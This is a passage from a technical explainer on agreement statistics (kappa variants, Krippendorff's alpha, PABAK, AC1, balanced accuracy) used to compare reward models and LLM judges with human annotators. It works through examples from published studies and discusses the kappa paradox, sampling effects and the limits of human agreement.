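Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa. Scott's pi, a 1955 coefficient, pools the two raters' labels before computing p_e. Artstein and Poesio blame the name for a lot of later confusion, since many studies that report a kappa for several raters actually computed a generalised pi.

The difference between pi and Cohen's kappa is usually small. In the 100-pair example, the pooled rate of picking the first response is 57.5%, which gives a p_e of 0.511 and a pi of 0.488, compared with 0.490 for Cohen's kappa. Pi is never higher than Cohen's kappa, and the two are equal when both raters use each label equally often. Pi equals 2p_o − 1 only when the pooled labels are balanced, so it isn't enough for the annotator to use both labels equally if the model favors one.

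Artstein and Poesio argue that the choice between pi and Cohen's kappa should depend on the question. Pi suits a test of whether an annotation procedure is reproducible, because anyone from the same pool might supply the next label and the raters' individual habits count as a source of disagreement. Cohen's kappa describes the particular raters who produced the data. It is the natural choice for comparing a reward model with an annotator, because the two are not interchangeable. But its chance baseline includes any difference in their label frequencies, so kappa doesn't fully penalize that difference, and an evaluator should report the frequencies as well.

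A third coefficient, S, sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories. With two categories, S equals 2p_o − 1, whether or not the data are balanced. Its weakness is that adding unused categories raises it. If two raters agree on 70% of pairs, S is 0.40, but offering them a "tie" option that neither uses would raise it to 0.55.

Klaus Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement and is defined as

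alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. Like pi, it pools everyone's labels. It also corrects for small samples by never pairing a label with itself when it computes D_e. In the five-pair example, D_o is 1 − 0.733 = 0.267. Two different votes drawn at random from the 15 will disagree with probability 2 × 9 × 6 / (15 × 14) = 0.514, so alpha is 0.48, compared with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44. With 500 pairs and the same proportions, both would be 0.44.

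Alpha has the practical advantage of allowing missing labels. If one annotator skips pair 4, Fleiss' formula no longer applies directly, but alpha can still use the other two votes. Alpha also works with any measure of distance between labels, so it can treat some disagreements as worse than others.

### Weighted kappa for graded preferences

Annotators often say how much better a response is, as well as which one is better. Ordinary kappa would then count "better" against "much better" as a complete disagreement, as bad as two annotators who strongly prefer opposite responses. Cohen published a weighted version in 1968 to fix this. It gives each combination of labels a penalty and compares the average penalty observed with the average expected if the raters labelled independently:

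weighted kappa = 1 − (observed penalty / expected penalty).

Weighted kappa is the same as ordinary Cohen's kappa when every disagreement has a penalty of 1. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the distance between the two labels.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used quadratic weights for a dataset of graded comparisons. Their annotators chose from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better). The scale had no zero because the researchers wanted annotators to look for small differences instead of declaring a tie. If distance is measured in points on this scale, a disagreement between −3 and 3 has a penalty of 36, while one between 2 and 3 has a penalty of 1.

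To see how much the weights matter, suppose two annotators grade six pairs.

| Pair | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| 6 | −3 | −2 | 1 |

The two annotators never give the same grade, so p_o is zero. Each uses every grade once, so p_e is 1/6 and ordinary kappa is −0.20. The mean squared distance between their grades is 2, but it would be 9.33 if the grades were independent, so weighted kappa is 1 − 2/9.33 = 0.79. Weighted kappa describes these annotators much better because their grades are never far apart.

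But they prefer different responses on pairs 3 and 4. If we keep only the direction of each preference, they agree on four of six pairs, and kappa is 0.33. Quadratic weights penalise a switch from "slightly better" to "slightly worse" as much as a move from "slightly better" to "much better". Software that counts steps between categories would penalise that switch even less, because −1 and 1 are neighbours on a scale without a zero. Anyone who wants to know whether a reward model picks the right response should therefore report agreement on direction separately.

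To use weighted kappa with a reward model, the evaluator also has to choose cut-offs that turn the model's score differences, such as 1.7, into grades. Those cut-offs should come from separate data, since tuning them on the test pairs would inflate kappa.

#### The effect of filtering the labels

In HelpSteer2-Preference, the annotators' raw labels had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Wang and colleagues had collected three to five labels for most pairs. Keeping only the three most similar labels on each pair, and dropping the 10% of pairs on which even these were more than two points apart, raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the pairs whose average label rounded to zero raised it again, to 0.878.

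They concluded that removing outliers effectively improves agreement. It may well give cleaner training data, but part of the increase in kappa comes from the filter itself. Three labels within two points of one another have a mean squared distance of at most 2.67. If the surviving labels were spread evenly over the six grades, weighted kappa would be at least 1 − 2.67/9.33 = 0.71, however carelessly the annotators had worked. The real labels cluster near the middle of the scale, so the minimum for this dataset is lower, but the filter still guarantees much of the agreement. The unfiltered kappa of 0.489 is the better estimate of how closely two annotators would agree on a new pair.

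The same applies to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the larger dataset that Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built with more than 6,400 annotators. After similar filtering, weighted kappa was 0.890 over 40,476 pairs. They attribute the high value to strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filtering, and the filtered figure alone can't separate these causes. They compare it with 0.878 for the older dataset, but the 0.890 includes pairs with an average label near zero and the 0.878 excludes them. The comparable figure for the older dataset appears to be 0.843.

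### Why rank positions make poor categories

When annotators rank several responses, Fleiss' kappa can be computed by treating "first place", "second place" and so on as categories. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *MORPHEUS*, which tested a system that writes dialogue in character. For each of 100 dialogues, three annotators each ranked six responses, five written by different models and one taken from the original dialogue. The resulting kappa was 0.65.

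The trouble is that this kappa counts only exact matches of position. Suppose one annotator ranks responses A, B, C and D as 1, 2, 3, 4, and another ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3. No response has the same position in both rankings, so p_o is 0. Each position accounts for a quarter of the labels, so p_e is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4, and

kappa = (0 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = −0.33.

This suggests that they agree less than chance would predict, even though they agree on four of the six pairs. Both prefer A and B to C and D, and they disagree only about A against B and C against D, so tau is +0.33.

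Other rankings show how little this kappa depends on order. Each row compares a second annotator's ranking with 1, 2, 3, 4.

| Ranks given to A, B, C, D | Matching positions | Kappa on positions | Pairs in the same order | Tau | Quadratic-weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 0 of 4 | −0.33 | 4 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0 of 4 | −0.33 | 3 of 6 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0 of 4 | −0.33 | 0 of 6 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
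| 4, 2, 3, 1 | 2 of 4 | 0.33 | 1 of 6 | −0.67 | −0.80 |

The first three rows have the same kappa, though one shows a mild disagreement and another a complete reversal. The last row has a positive kappa because both annotators give B and C the same ranks, even though they disagree about the best response, the worst response and five of the six pairs.

The 0.65 in *MORPHEUS* is therefore hard to interpret. If annotators used each of the six positions equally often, this kappa means two annotators put a response in the same position about 71% of the time, or in slightly more than four of the six positions. When two rankings match in exactly four positions, the other two responses have swapped places. The annotators then disagree on one of 15 pairs if those two responses are neighbours, but on nine if they are the top and bottom responses. The annotators may have agreed very well, but the kappa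 isn't enough to establish that.

One remedy is to break each ranking into pairwise choices and compute agreement on those. Others are to use Kendall's tau or to give kappa quadratic weights. For two rankings of n items without ties, the expected squared distance between positions is (n² − 1)/6, and substituting this into the formula for weighted kappa gives exactly Spearman's rho.

### Where "moderate" and "substantial" come from

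Tang and colleagues called their 0.65 "substantial agreement", a term from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). The table adds the pairwise accuracy that corresponds to each Landis and Koch band when the labels are balanced.

| Kappa | Label | Accuracy on balanced pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | Below 50% |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight | 50–60% |
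| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | 60–70% |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | 70–80% |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | 80–90% |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | 90–100% |

Landis and Koch labelled ranges of kappa as benchmarks for discussing one example consistently. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had reviewed the same patient records and sorted the patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for 64 of 149 Winnipeg patients and 33 of 69 New Orleans patients. Cohen's kappa is 0.21 for the first group and 0.30 for the second, so both count as "fair", though the neurologists disagreed about more than half the patients. Landis and Koch called the divisions between labels "clearly arbitrary".

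Other fields have set different thresholds. Artstein and Poesio report that values above 0.4 are often considered adequate in medicine. Computational linguists mostly adopted a stricter convention from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, in which values above 0.8 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. Krippendorff, whose work that convention comes from, later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard", and according to a 2002 textbook on content analysis, only values of 0.9 or more would satisfy everyone.

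For balanced pairs, a kappa of 0.4 corresponds to 70% accuracy, 0.67 to 83%, 0.8 to 90% and 0.9 to 95%. GPT-4's 85% agreement with annotators on MT-Bench, with ties excluded, would be a kappa of about 0.70. That is "substantial" on one scale but supports only tentative conclusions on another. What counts as a good kappa depends on the use, as the York notes point out, and the same is true of accuracy. Skewed labels can also change kappa even when raw agreement stays the same, which is another reason not to apply one set of thresholds everywhere.

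### Agreement is not correctness

Kappa treats the two raters alike. Swapping the rows and columns of the reward model's table doesn't change the result, so the annotator's choices don't count as the correct answers. Artstein and Poesio make the same point about human annotators, who may agree because they share a prejudice.

Suppose the longer response is correct on 60 of 100 pairs, and a reward model and an annotator both always choose the longer response. If the longer response appears first in half of the pairs, Cohen's kappa between the model and the annotator is 1. But each is wrong on 40 pairs, and the kappa between either of them and the correct answers is 0.2. Adding annotators who also always choose the longer response would make the agreement look better supported, but it would not improve accuracy.

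A high kappa among annotators also doesn't guarantee that their labels will train a good reward model. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which agreement coefficients predicted machine-learning success poorly. Noisy labels could still train a model well if the disagreements had no pattern, but even fairly consistent labels caused problems when the disagreements had a pattern the model could learn. In the earlier experiment, randomly flipping 20% of the preference labels did no visible harm, which fits the first of these results.

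## Why can similar raw agreement come with very different kappa values?

A reward model and an annotator who agree on 90% of items can have a kappa of 0.80, 0.44 or slightly below zero. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this problem in a 1990 paper, *High agreement but low kappa*, and statisticians now call it the kappa paradox. It arises because two raters who both use one label most of the time will often agree by chance, which leaves little room for agreement beyond that.

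Shuffled preference pairs are usually close to balanced, so the paradox rarely affects them. It matters more for labels such as safe or unsafe, and for preference data that an evaluator has coded or sampled in an unbalanced way.

### Three samples with 90% agreement

Suppose a developer labels 100 responses "safe" or "unsafe" by applying a cut-off to a reward model's scores, and an annotator labels the same responses.

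| | Balanced sample | Skewed sample | Very skewed sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose safe | 45 | 85 | 90 |
| Only the model chooses safe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the annotator chooses safe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both choose unsafe | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.905 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 | −0.05 |

The raters disagree on ten responses in every sample. Kappa equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreements, so here it varies only with the number we would expect from independent raters. That number is 50 in the balanced sample, 18 in the skewed sample and 9.5 in the very skewed one. Ten disagreements are a fifth of the number expected in the balanced sample but slightly more than the number expected in the very skewed one, where kappa is therefore just below zero.

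Kappa is also less precise when labels are skewed. A common approximation for its standard error is √(p_o(1 − p_o)/n)/(1 − p_e), which gives 0.06 for the balanced sample and 0.17 for the skewed one. The 95% interval for the skewed sample runs from about 0.12 to 0.77. The skewed and very skewed samples differ in only five responses, but their kappa values differ by about 0.5.

### Prevalence and rater bias

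Two features of the table determine chance agreement. Prevalence is how often each label occurs, and rater bias is a difference between the raters in how often they use a label. For two labels, define

- PI = the share of items both raters call safe, minus the share both call unsafe
- BI = the share only the model calls safe, minus the share only the annotator calls safe.

Chance agreement is then (1 + PI² − BI²)/2, and substituting this into the kappa formula gives

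kappa = (2p_o − 1 − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²).

In the skewed sample, PI is 0.80 and BI is zero, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64) = 0.44.

At a fixed observed agreement, skewed prevalence lowers kappa, while rater bias raises it. Suppose two raters both choose safe on 60 of 100 responses and both choose unsafe on 20. They disagree on the other 20, with each rater choosing safe on 10 of them. Their kappa is 0.52. If one rater is more lenient and chooses safe on all 20, kappa rises to 0.55. The lenient rater hasn't become more accurate, but the raters' label frequencies have moved apart, which lowers the agreement expected by chance.

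Prevalence usually affects kappa much more than bias does. BI can't exceed the share of disagreements, so at 90% agreement BI² is at most 0.01, whereas PI² can be as high as 0.81.

### The case for kappa on skewed data

A low kappa can be justified even when raw agreement is high. In the very skewed sample, the model and the annotator agree on 90% of responses but never both choose unsafe. A model that labelled every response safe would agree with this annotator 95% of the time, so 90% agreement is no evidence that the model can recognise an unsafe response. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) defend chance correction with the same numbers in *Rating Roulette*. They point out that two raters who each use the same label 95% of the time should agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so 90% agreement is slightly worse than chance.

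In *AdversaBench*, a small study, Khandelwal (2026) asked three LLM judges whether a language model had failed each of a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Llama 3.3 70B passed one response and GPT-OSS 120B passed three. They agreed on 87% of verdicts, but chance agreement was 0.873 and kappa was −0.053. Khandelwal gives the sample size as 45, but these figures fit 30 prompts, the size of the pilot. If the sample was 30, no two of the three judges passed the same response.

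This doesn't establish that the judges were guessing. Suppose one judge passes one of 30 responses and another passes three. If their choices are unrelated, there is a 90% chance that they pass no response in common, but two fairly good judges could easily have no overlap either. Khandelwal therefore treats the near-zero kappa as a sign of skewed prevalence and also reports how often the panel split, which was never on reasoning prompts but on 33% of instruction-following prompts.

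A low kappa on a skewed sample can mean either that the raters are poor or that the sample has too few rare cases to judge the raters. The best way to find out which is to collect more rare cases.

### PABAK, AC1 and balanced accuracy

Statisticians have proposed several alternatives to kappa for skewed data. The table shows three of them for the earlier samples and for a model that labels every response safe, where the annotator labels 95% of the same responses safe.

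| | Balanced sample | Skewed sample | Very skewed sample | Constant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Balanced accuracy | 90% | 72% | 47% | 50% |

**PABAK**, or prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, replaces the two agreement counts with their average and does the same for the two disagreement counts. In the skewed sample, 85 and 5 both become 45, which turns the table into the balanced one. Ordinary kappa on the new table is always

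PABAK = 2p_o − 1.

PABAK is thus observed agreement on a different scale, and for two labels it equals the coefficient S. It is useful for comparing studies with different prevalences, but it adds no information about whether the raters can recognise the rare label. The constant model scores 0.90 even though it never predicts that label.

**AC1**, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed, keeps the usual form of kappa but changes chance agreement to

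p_e = (1/(K − 1)) × Σ π_k(1 − π_k),

where K is the number of labels and π_k is the average share of items to which the raters give label k. With two labels, this is 2π(1 − π). Gwet's idea is that raters guess only on difficult items, and that a sample where nearly everything gets the same label probably has few of these. Skew therefore lowers chance agreement in AC1, the opposite of what it does in kappa. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes, AC1's chance term can never exceed 0.5, even if some raters answer at random.

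The main objection to AC1 is that it can give a high score to raters whose choices are unrelated. Two raters who each call 90% of responses safe, independently of each other, will agree 82% of the time. AC1 estimates chance agreement at 0.18, which gives them a score of 0.78. That score is reasonable if the raters know that most responses are safe and rarely guess, but the table of labels can't show whether that is true.

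*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) compared the two coefficients on psychiatric diagnoses of 67 patients and found AC1 more stable. Gwet was a co-author. Stability is a weak argument for AC1 here, because a coefficient can stay high simply by responding less to failures on a rare diagnosis. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also points out that AC1 values shouldn't be called "moderate" or "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale, which was meant for kappa.

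**Balanced accuracy** treats the annotator's labels as correct and averages the model's accuracy on each label:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (accuracy on safe responses + accuracy on unsafe responses).

In the skewed sample, the model matches 85 of the annotator's 90 safe labels and five of the ten unsafe ones, so its balanced accuracy is (94.4% + 50%)/2 = 72%. A model that gives every item the same label always scores 50%. Haldar and Hockenmaier used balanced accuracy for LLM judges that checked whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. Qwen 3 averaged 79.4% in single runs and Llama 3.1 averaged 59.1%.

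Balanced accuracy gives the rare label as much weight as the common one, even when there are few examples of it. The 95% interval for five correct out of ten rare-label examples is 24% to 76%, and this alone would put the model's balanced accuracy anywhere from 59% to 85%.

Annotator mistakes can also make balanced accuracy depend on prevalence. For example, a perfect model might be scored against an annotator who mislabels 5% of responses at random. If 50 of 1,000 responses are unsafe, the annotator will correctly flag about 47.5 of them and wrongly flag about 47.5 safe ones. The model then matches only half of the annotator's unsafe labels, and its balanced accuracy is about 75%. With 500 unsafe responses, the same model's balanced accuracy would be 95%.

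An evaluator can avoid relying on any one coefficient by publishing the full table of counts.

### When the preferred response always comes first

If the chosen response is coded as "first" on every pair, the reference label never varies, which is an extreme case of skew. The table gives the counts for a reward model that is right on 95% of 200 pairs, before and after an evaluator randomises the positions.

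| | Preferred response always first | Randomised positions |
|---|---|---|
| Model and reference both choose first | 190 | 95 |
| Only the reference chooses first | 10 | 5 |
| Only the model chooses first | 0 | 5 |
| Model and reference both choose second | 0 | 95 |
| Observed agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Chance agreement | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.00 | 0.90 |

With the fixed order, kappa would also be zero for a model that was right on 55% of pairs. For a perfect model, the formula becomes 0/0, so kappa is undefined.

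An evaluator can fix this for a standard reward model by relabelling the existing results, since the model's scores don't depend on the order. An LLM judge has to judge the pairs again because its verdicts can depend on the order.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) encountered this problem in *Reliability without Validity*, when they tested 21 LLM judges. They had predicted that kappa on RewardBench would be at most 0.05 because the correct responses were all in first position. After they randomised the positions, kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898, and they recorded the prediction as refuted. They say every judge would have a kappa of exactly zero with the fixed order. In their appendix, they attribute this to a collapse in chance agreement, but chance agreement rises until it equals observed agreement.

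Randomisation corrects the calculation but doesn't remove a judge's own preference for a position. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues showed Qwen 3 8B each pair in both orders, and its rate of choosing the first response was 19 percentage points away from 50%. Yet when they repeated the test, its verdicts were almost identical (alpha of 0.992). This self-agreement wasn't evidence of good judgement, because a judge that always chose the first response would also agree with itself perfectly.

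### Recovering chance agreement from published figures

Studies often publish observed agreement and kappa without chance agreement. Rearranging the kappa formula recovers it:

p_e = (p_o − kappa) / (1 − kappa).

This works only if both figures use the same items and labels, and if kappa is unweighted. The answer can then be compared with the lowest chance agreement the labels allow. If raters use K labels at the same rates p_k, chance agreement is Σp_k². This can't be below 1/K, because Σ(p_k − 1/K)² = Σp_k² − 1/K and a sum of squares can't be negative. Fleiss' kappa uses pooled frequencies, so this minimum always applies to it.

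While building a video reward model, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (*SoliReward*, 2025) had five annotators label AI-generated videos. The annotators passed or failed a single video in one task and compared two videos in the other.

| Task | Observed agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail one video | 77.33% | 0.493 | 0.55 |
| Compare two videos | 54.67% | 0.349 | 0.30 |

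The annotators agreed 23 percentage points more often on the pass-or-fail task, but that task also had a much higher chance level. Its implied chance level of 0.55 is what we would expect if about two thirds of the labels were the same, either pass or fail. The implied chance level for comparisons, 0.30, is below one third, so if both figures describe the same data, that task must have had more labels than just first, second and tie.

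We can put the tasks on a common scale by converting each kappa to the accuracy it would represent on balanced two-way choices, which gives 75% for single videos and 67% for comparisons. Lian and colleagues' conclusion that single-video labels were more consistent still holds, but the gap is much smaller than in the raw figures.

The sample was probably small as well. Krippendorff's alpha includes a small-sample correction that Fleiss' kappa lacks, and the differences between the two here are consistent with about 60 comparisons and 70 to 80 single videos. These are estimates from rounded coefficients, not published sample sizes.

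### A mismatch in the study of 21 LLM judges

Norman and colleagues mainly argue that raw agreement greatly overstates how well LLM judges perform. On MT-Bench, they report that the share of exact matches with human labels was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. They call the gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement, which they put at about one third.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact match of 0.849 and kappa of 0.511 are inconsistent with the paper's description of the labels as balanced. With chance agreement at one third, an exact match of 0.849 gives a kappa of 0.77. For kappa to be 0.511, chance agreement would have to be 0.69. If the judge and the annotators used the labels at the same rates, one label would need to account for about 82% of their answers to produce that much chance agreement.

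The likely reason is that exact match and kappa cover different items. Norman and colleagues exclude human ties from exact match but may include them in kappa. They don't specify, but they compute kappa against "the human label set", and an appendix lists 2,391 MT-Bench items with the labels A, B and Tie.

The published results make it possible to test this explanation. Assume that annotators tie on a share t of items and otherwise choose A and B equally often, and that the judge also uses A and B equally but never ties. If m is exact match without the human ties, then over all items

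- observed agreement = m(1 − t)
- chance agreement = (1 − t)/2
- kappa = (2m − 1)(1 − t)/(1 + t).

A tie share between 15% and 22% reproduces the reported kappa for each of the 21 judges. The share should be the same for all of them, but some judges probably call ties, so the variation is unsurprising.

Krippendorff's alpha provides a second test. For Claude Sonnet 4, a tie share of 21.8% reproduces the reported kappa of 0.440. The same assumptions predict the published alphas for both Claude Sonnet 4 (0.423) and GPT-5.4-mini (0.358). It seems very likely that kappa included human ties and exact match did not, though this is an inference.

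If so, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with people on about 66% of all items. About 18 points of its drop from 84% exact match to a kappa of 0.44 would then come from including the ties, and about 22 from correcting for chance. Excluding ties from both figures would give a kappa of about 0.69.

The mismatch can also affect which judge looks better. Claude Sonnet 4 had a slightly higher exact match than Llama 3.3 70B (0.843 against 0.841) but a lower kappa (0.440 against 0.465). This may be because Llama correctly called more ties, which would count towards kappa but not exact match.

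#### Do balanced labels raise chance agreement?

The average gap between exact match and kappa was about 39 points on MT-Bench, 10 on RewardBench and 24 on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct. Norman and colleagues argue that the gaps differ because balanced labels raise chance agreement. But when raters have the same label frequencies, balance lowers chance agreement, which equals Σp_k² and is smallest when every label is equally common. Chance agreement can fall below that minimum when raters' frequencies differ, but balancing the labels still doesn't raise it in general.

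After position randomisation, RewardBench's two labels are about equally common, so chance agreement should be close to 0.5. Norman and colleagues assume a lower value, one third, for MT-Bench.

A simpler explanation for the smaller gaps between observed agreement and kappa on RewardBench is that judges made fewer errors there. With two balanced labels, kappa is 2p_o − 1, where p_o is observed agreement, so the gap is 1 − p_o, the error rate. The judges were wrong on 4% to 17% of RewardBench pairs, and their gaps were 6 to 21 points. On JudgeBench, error rates reached 36% and gaps reached 39 points.

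The reported gaps between raw agreement and kappa are a little larger than the error rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% on JudgeBench, which would give a kappa of 0.93 on balanced pairs, but its reported kappa was 0.841. Exact match may also have left out some of the judges' ties or unusable answers. Norman and colleagues recommend publishing kappa beside raw agreement, which is sensible if both cover the same items.

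### Majority votes and pairwise agreement

Haldar and Hockenmaier also compared raw and chance-corrected agreement on MT-Bench, using 761 items with at least two human votes. Human annotators had an accuracy of 0.827 but an alpha of 0.478. Among the LLM judges, GPT-4 had an accuracy of 0.671 and an alpha of 0.396, and Qwen 3 had 0.719 and 0.426. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that accuracy is inflated because it ignores chance agreement.

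Correcting for chance accounts for only part of the difference between accuracy and alpha. Accuracy here compares a rater with the majority of annotators, while alpha compares the annotators' votes with one another. When three annotators split two to one, two of the three match the majority, so accuracy is 67%, but only one of the three pairs agrees, so pairwise agreement is 33%.

If every item had three votes and a majority, and each annotator's own vote counted towards that majority, an accuracy of 82.7% would correspond to 65% agreement between pairs of annotators. Zheng and colleagues found a similar rate, 63%, between two humans on MT-Bench's opening questions with ties included. Using 65% instead of 82.7% lowers the implied chance agreement from 0.67 to about 0.34, which is plausible for three labels.

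The calculation is rough because some items had only two votes and because Haldar and Hockenmaier used an ordinal version of alpha. They ordered the votes with a tie in between A and B, so a vote for A counted as closer to a tie than to a vote for B. But the calculation suggests that much of the gap between 0.827 and 0.478 comes from using a majority vote as the reference.

### How sampling changes kappa

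Even a correctly calculated kappa may not apply to the data on which a developer wants to use the model. Suppose a reward model flags 90% of unsafe responses and clears 90% of safe ones.

| Share of responses that are unsafe | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.88 | 0.14 |

The model is the same in every row, with a balanced accuracy of 90%. Its kappa is 0.80 when tested on equal numbers of safe and unsafe responses. If only 1% of real responses are unsafe, its kappa on them will be 0.14, and most of the responses it flags will be safe.

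Stratified sampling, which deliberately includes enough of each kind of item, is still a good way to learn about rare cases. But to estimate agreement on the original data, the evaluator has to weight each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. If a pool has 9,900 safe responses and 100 unsafe ones, and the evaluator tests 100 of each, every safe response should count 99 times as much as an unsafe one. The weighted table then gives a kappa of about 0.14.

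Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, used a stratified sample to check an image judge. They were testing whether image generators benefit from writing a plan before drawing, using eight versions of the planning text, including no plan. The judge, a general vision-language model, scored each image from 0 to 2 on how well it matched a description. For each version, they selected seven images at each of the judge's scores, 168 in all, and asked four annotators to score them.

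The judge's weighted kappa with individual annotators ranged from 0.532 to 0.581, compared with an average of 0.531 between two annotators. It reached 0.729 against the annotators' majority, which is easier to match than another individual. The annotators' exact agreement was 57.6% and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.350, which implies chance agreement of 0.35, a reasonable value for a sample with many images at each of three scores. The same formula gives a negative chance agreement for the judge's 67.9% exact agreement with the majority and kappa of 0.729, because that kappa is weighted.

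All these figures describe a sample in which the judge gave each score equally often. When Xu and colleagues reweighted the images to compare average scores, the judge's average was 0.067 points below the average annotator's on the 0–2 scale. The judge was slightly stricter, but this comparison doesn't measure agreement, because a judge could have the same average as people and still disagree with them about every image. Xu and colleagues did not report a reweighted kappa, so we don't know how closely the judge agrees with people on the full set of images.

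A further test revealed a bias in the judge that had not shown up in the stratified sample. On 40 new prompts, the judge scored images made from a reference description 0.38 points higher than those made from the generator's own reasoning, while two annotators found a difference of only 0.03 points (standard error 0.11). The stratified sample had only 21 images for each version of the text, too few to detect a bias of this kind smaller than about 0.45 points. Xu and colleagues withdrew their claim that the reference description produced better images.

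## How much do people agree with each other, and what ceiling does that put on a reward model?

When two people choose between the same two AI responses, they usually agree on about 65% to 85% of pairs. A reward model tested against individual people's choices can't score 100%, because it gives one answer per pair and people give different ones. The highest score any model could reach is the noise ceiling. It is usually higher than the rate at which people agree with one another, though researchers often assume the two are equal. If people agree on 73% of pairs, the ceiling lies somewhere between 73% and 84%, depending on how the disagreements are spread over the pairs.

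### How often people agree

For *RMB*, a benchmark for reward models, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had three students compare 200 pairs of responses without allowing ties. Before choosing, the students picked the five features they thought most important for each prompt from a list of features that a good response might have. *RMB* reports agreement of 70% on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. On balanced pairs, these rates correspond to kappas of 0.40 and 0.72.

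Agreement also depends on which responses are compared. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reused 64,832 human choices between summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected in 2020. Researchers on that earlier project agreed with one another about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% when one came from a weaker model and the other was written by a person. Across the whole dataset, annotators agreed 72% of the time. The researchers agreed about 95% of the time after discussing the pairs, but their judgments were no longer independent.

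Some of these pairs had many votes. On one pair, 22 annotators split 11 to 11 between two summaries of a question about a road trip across the United States. On another, where one summary contained a sentence that made little sense, all 22 chose the other summary. An average of 72% can therefore include both unanimous pairs and evenly split ones.

Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (*TASTE*, 2026) paid professional designers about $90 an hour to rank AI-generated posters, logos and other graphics. Krippendorff's alpha for their overall rankings was only about 0.19.

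### Why people disagree

The simplest cause of disagreement is carelessness, which researchers can detect by showing annotators the same item twice. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) compared annotators with themselves and with one another on 17 sets of posts. Self-agreement was higher in every set but one, which contained many low-quality Spanish labels. *Consistency is Key* (2023) argues that comparing the two rates helps separate sources of disagreement, but notes that language researchers very rarely report self-agreement.

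Suppose annotators agree with themselves on 90% of repeated pairs and with one another on 70%. If slips are random, each annotator reports their settled preference about 95% of the time. Without slips, agreement between annotators would rise to only 75%, because their settled preferences differ on a quarter of pairs. This calculation underestimates how often annotators slip if they remember their first answers.

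Unclear instructions can make even careful people disagree. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), three experts judged whether each response to an image and a question was correct, and which of two responses was better. In pilot rounds, some experts marked down responses over details they couldn't determine from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The revised instructions told them to look only for major errors and omissions. All three then agreed on correctness 75% of the time, up from 61%. With two possible answers, this means that any two experts agreed 83% of the time on average, up from 74%.

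The rate of "non-disagreement" on comparisons rose from 63% to 75%. This rate is probably the share of pairs on which no two experts preferred opposite responses. If so, three people guessing evenly among first, second and tie would score 56%, so the experts started close to chance. Practice over the pilot rounds may explain part of the improvement. The new instructions also narrowed the question, since the experts now ignored flaws that some of them had cared about.

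Annotators may also see the same flaw but disagree about how serious it is. Zhu and colleagues' designers marked each image as having no hallucination, a minor one or a major one. On more than half the images, the designers split only between "no" and "minor". Individual designers called between 3% and 26% of the images "major". Defining the categories more clearly might remove much of this disagreement, but more careful work under the same instructions probably wouldn't.

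Sometimes the responses are too similar for people to agree on which is better. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) had 15 annotators compare each pair of clips from four commercial text-to-speech systems. It then split each pair's annotators into random halves of seven or eight people and compared the two majority preferences. These matched on 53% of pairs, compared with 81% in a dataset with more audible flaws. Agreement of 53% is barely above chance, so there is hardly any shared preference for a reward model to learn.

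#### Differences in taste and values

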